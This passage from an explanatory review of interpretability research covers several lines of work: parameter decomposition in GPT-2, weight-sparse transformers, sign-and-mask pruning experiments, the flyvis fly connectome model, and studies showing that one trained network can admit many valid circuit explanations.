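Cao and colleagues also tested ASPD on a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already described. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the circuit helps the model predict "Mary" by detecting that "John" appears twice. They split all 72 matrices in the model's layers into parts, found parts that respond to repeated names, and traced how these pass the information to later heads. Removing one pair of parts from the weights largely stopped a later head from attending to the repeated name.

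### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers to be easier to read from the start. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

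They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They removed a unit by fixing its activity at its average value. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss.

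The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes (mostly neurons and individual channels of the token vectors) and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

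A circuit that tracks brackets in lists led to a prediction about how the model would fail. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list had the opposite effect, causing flat lists to be read as nested.

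These predictions are stronger evidence than the small size of the circuits, because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuits. Removing the circuits from the full models also severely reduced performance on the tasks. Replacing a unit's activity with its average is a fairly gentle test, though. The circuits did much worse when the researchers used values from other text instead, and Gao and colleagues do not consider the circuits fully faithful.

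The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

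They therefore also trained sparse models to imitate dense ones, with small networks translating between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and neither test shows that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

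*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of Pythia-70m, a dense language model used for comparison.

### Where data are still needed

Most of these methods use a network's activations at some stage. The exceptions are shallow networks whose inputs and outputs already have a meaning, such as pixels as input and digits as output, or one word as input and the next as output. Deeper networks also have intermediate features, and researchers usually determine what these represent by running the network on data.

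| Method | What the data are for | Largest models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Curve circuits | Identifying what the neurons detect | One family of neurons in InceptionV1 |
| Products of attention weights | Not needed in one-layer models | Very small models without MLPs |
| Bilinear layers | Not needed in one-layer models; finding features in deeper ones | Single layers of a 16-layer language model |
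| Parameter decomposition with VPD | Choosing the parts and naming them | All 24 layer matrices of a model with 67 million parameters |
| Parameter decomposition with ASPD | Choosing the parts and naming them | All 72 layer matrices of GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B |
| Weight-sparse training | Finding circuits and naming their units | Models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |

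Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to find some sparse circuits without task-specific data. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit, so a person could check them all. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers expect this circuit would be difficult to trace from the weights alone.

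## What the fly results imply for reading weights

An artificial network's weights, biases, architecture and input determine every activation, so anyone who has the network's file can find its activity by running it. For the A→B→C chain, such a file would list the two gains that a fly modeller does not know.

A network with known weights therefore lacks the fly's main source of underdetermination, and flyvis's success in predicting recordings is only weak evidence about whether people can explain a network from its weights. A trained flyvis model is itself fully known. The released files contain all 734 parameters, so a researcher can simulate any cell's response to any film. Even so, Dhawan found that circuits differ between the models, and concluded that a connectome lets researchers test claims about mechanisms but doesn't determine a unique mechanism.

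### A connectome as an incomplete set of weights

Some researchers treat biological wiring and artificial weights as closely comparable. Lappalainen and colleagues note that every neuron and synapse in flyvis corresponds to one in the fly, whereas in earlier networks trained on visual tasks, only whole layers corresponded to brain regions. In *Polarity is all you need to learn and transfer faster* (2023), Wang, Powell and colleagues compare the signs of connections in brains and artificial networks, and argue that development gives animals a useful set of signs and learning then mostly changes the strengths. In their tests, artificial networks learned from less data when the researchers set suitable signs in advance, although preset signs were a disadvantage in some situations.

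The case against applying the fly results to reading weights rests on what a connectome omits, which Scheffer and Meinertzhagen listed at length. A connectome resembles a weight file that keeps the connections and their signs but has lost most of the information about their strengths. Machine-learning researchers have made files like this while studying how to train sparse networks.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits or photographs. They kept only the largest weights in each trained network, using a list called a mask to record which ones remained. Earlier work had shown that such a pruned network trains well again from its original starting weights but poorly from new random ones. Zhou and colleagues found that new starting values also work if each has the same sign as the original, even when all the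 values in a layer have the same magnitude.

They then replaced the weights with signed constants and did no further training, using a mask that kept large weights whose sign had stayed the same. The best of these networks classified 86% of the digits and 41% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The mask and signs therefore contain much information about the task. Some of that information indirectly reflects strength, because the mask keeps the weights that training made largest.

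*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) repeated the retraining test on ResNet50, a much larger image classifier, with 90% of its weights removed.

| What the retrained network starts with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pruned network, for comparison | 74.68% |
| Mask and final signs, with random magnitudes | 74.88% |
| Mask and final magnitudes, with random signs | 70.94% |
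| Mask only | 70.6% |

With two other pruning methods, the signs also recovered the original accuracy and the magnitudes added little. This fits the flyvis tests, where models lost the correct ON and OFF preferences without synapse signs but kept them without synapse counts.

However, the signs are not always enough. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, used a different pruning method and found that the mask and signs worked no better than the mask alone unless they also kept the parameters of the normalization layers. These parameters set the scale and offset of the network's activity, so they resemble a neuron's gain and excitability. The researchers then changed the pruning procedure so that the network learned to tolerate untrained normalization parameters. In ResNet50 with 14% of its weights, the usual procedure gave 74.58% accuracy, which fell to 71.94% after retraining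 from the mask and signs. With the new procedure, accuracy was 73.63% before retraining and 73.65% after.

These experiments measured accuracy, but a fly modeller needs to know whether each unit behaves as it did before. Oh and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this by gradually blending the parameters of the retrained and original networks. The error stayed low throughout, which suggests that the two solutions are related. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this more directly in their digit simulation by comparing individual units, which agreed well only when the wiring was sparse.

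### What flyvis had that a language model lacks

Lappalainen and colleagues could fill in the missing connection strengths because the fly's visual system is unusually orderly and physiologists already knew a lot about it. Researchers studying a language model have only some of these advantages.

| Advantage in flyvis | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Cell types, which cut the unknowns to 734 | None built in |
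| 721 columns with the same wiring | The same weights at every token position |
| Neurons with names and known responses | Numbered units, or features that researchers name after training |
| A task matched to the circuit | Next-token prediction, which covers many different abilities |
| Recordings that the modellers did not use for fitting | The model's own activations, which researchers can measure and change freely |

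With a complete weight file, cell types and columns are no longer needed to estimate parameters, but they would still reduce how much has to be explained. An account of one T4c cell applies to all 721 of them. Similarly, an account of one attention head in a language model applies at every token position in the text. Each of the model's units still needs its own account, because each has its own weights.

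The matched task helped in a different way. Researchers know what they trained a language model to do, but next-token prediction is too broad to suggest the purpose of a particular unit. Narrow tasks like those of Gao and colleagues give researchers a specific function to look for, although they have to think of the task first.

Training can also produce units that are easier to name. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that limits how many neurons can be active at once, rather than how many weights are nonzero. An automated test measured how well short descriptions of 100 of its neurons predicted when they were active. The average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model's accuracy was therefore about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found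 a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

Good names for language-model neurons would replace only part of what cell types provide. Researchers who study one neuron of a fly cell type learn something about the others. Two language-model neurons with similar descriptions may have quite different connections, so a researcher would have to examine both. The names may also apply only in some contexts. Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits kept a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

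The work is also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Explaining a weight's role in one task may therefore leave most of its uses unexplained.

### Whether sparse networks are easier to explain

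In Lappalainen and colleagues' simulation, sparse wiring helped because it left fewer connection strengths to guess. That benefit disappears when the weights file lists every strength, so the simulation is not evidence that sparse networks are easier to explain. Other experiments have tested that directly, with conflicting results.

The small circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse language models are the best evidence in favour of reading weights. When they enlarged a model without adding nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller and its predictions better. They caution that circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand the circuit.

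*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found no such benefit in a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights and retrained the rest. For each of 100 kinds of object, such as alligators, Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image showed that object.

Pruning did make the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. The modularity score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed. But the circuits did not shrink. They contained on average 15% of the 74,160 nodes (about 11,000) in the dense model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. Circuits for different objects also shared at least as many nodes as before pruning.

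Retraining alone can change a network, so Zhang also retrained a copy without pruning it. Its circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points, and those of a comparable pruned model grew by another 0.58. A further test suggested that the circuits were meaningful. In a model that was pruned but not retrained, restoring the weights inside one object's circuit recovered most of the model's lost ability to recognize that object, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped much less.

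Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Measured by weights instead of nodes, Zhang's circuits shrank to about a third and a ninth of their original size after pruning, but pruning had removed a similar share of the weights everywhere. The tasks also differ, since closing a quotation mark requires far less information than recognizing an alligator. Another likely cause is that Gao and colleagues trained their models to work with few weights, while Zhang removed weights from a model that had already learned to use them all. If so, sparse weights alone are a poor sign that a network will be easy to explain.

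### Several explanations for one known network

A known network can still have several explanations. Suppose that a network receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has three hidden units:

p = a + b

q = a + b

r = max(0, a + b − 1)

It answers yes if p + q − 4r is greater than 0. When the inputs add up to 0, 1 or 2, this total is 0, 2 or 0, so the answers are correct. Using only p and r gives totals of 0, 1 and −2, so the answers are still correct. Using only q and r also gives the right answers, so at least three circuits compute XOR.

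The units' roles are also ambiguous. The value of p can be 0, 1 or 2. If we treat only 0 as "off", p detects that at least one input is on (OR). If we treat both 0 and 1 as "off", it detects that both inputs are on (AND). Labelling p as OR and q as AND is consistent with the network's answers, and so is the reverse.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such alternatives in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR. They ran every possible circuit within it in isolation and found 85 that always gave the correct answer. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

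They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced the units' activity with the activity those units had on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

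In flyvis, models that disagree about T4c predict different activity, so one recording can rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues' explanations all describe a network whose activity is already known, so another recording would not help. The number of explanations depends on how strictly researchers test them and on which ones they treat as different. XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The same algorithm carried out by different units also counts as a separate explanation.

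Several researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a task in which the model continues a sequence it has seen before, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with one group of tokens also worked for the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

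They concluded that the search had found different versions of one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, and the tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms. They also kept only the connections the search had selected. A looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between the circuits.

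*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result, that alternative circuits were not interchangeable. Both results could be correct, because it varied seven analysis choices, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied mainly the input tokens. Some choices may change only which of several equivalent connections a search selects, while others may change the function of the circuit it finds.

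Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a kind of demonstration that researchers often use as evidence for a circuit. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires. In three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity with values from a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

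The full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test. The subsets may also be redundant parts of one mechanism, which would be a milder problem than several incompatible algorithms.

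Researchers disagree about whether multiple explanations are a problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some ambiguity is unavoidable when comparing networks. If two networks can run the same algorithm in different ways, one interpretation has to fit more than one circuit. Interpretations of the same circuit can also differ in detail.

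Choosing the simplest explanation does not always leave only one either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network turns one minimal explanation into another. The XOR network above has such a symmetry, because exchanging p and q turns one two-unit circuit into the other, and neither is simpler. The paper argues that anyone who believes a network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

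### Networks with the same task and different weights

An explanation of one network may also not apply to another that learned the same task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks to measure how much their solutions vary. The tasks were remembering the latest signal on each input, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

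To compare two networks' weights, W₁ and W₂, they calculated

distance = min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P is any reordering of the second network's units, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose that W₁ is [[0, 1], [2, 0]] and W₂ is [[0, 2], [1, 0]]. Swapping the two units in W₂ makes it identical to W₁, so the distance is 0. To compare dynamics, the researchers fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next pattern of activity from the current one, then measured how similar the rules were after the best possible rotation.

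Making the task harder, either by adding inputs and outputs or by lengthening the delay between the two pulses, made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Harder tasks changed the weights more during training, which probably moved different networks further apart. When the researchers controlled for how strongly training changed the networks' internal features, larger networks had more similar dynamics and weights. A penalty that pushed many weights towards zero also made both more similar, so sparse connections may make separately trained networks more consistent even if they don't make each one easier to explain.

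Some of the measured distance between weights may be irrelevant to what the networks compute. The response function in these networks is symmetric around zero, so reversing the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The distance between the two versions is still greater than zero. Distance can also grow just because the weights become larger.

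The similarity in dynamics depends partly on the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to train networks one after another, penalizing each new network if the activity of earlier ones predicts its activity. This produced solutions that ordinary training had not. These networks held information in continually changing patterns of activity rather than stable ones, and some performed better under difficult conditions that were not part of their training. Similar dynamics across ordinarily trained networks therefore do not prove that a task has only one solution.

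A fly modeller also needs more than similar dynamics. Huang and colleagues' comparison allows rotations, so its result doesn't depend on which unit carries which signal. If two versions of flyvis were identical except that T4c and T4d had swapped roles, their dynamics would count as identical, although one version would predict the wrong preferred direction for both cell types.
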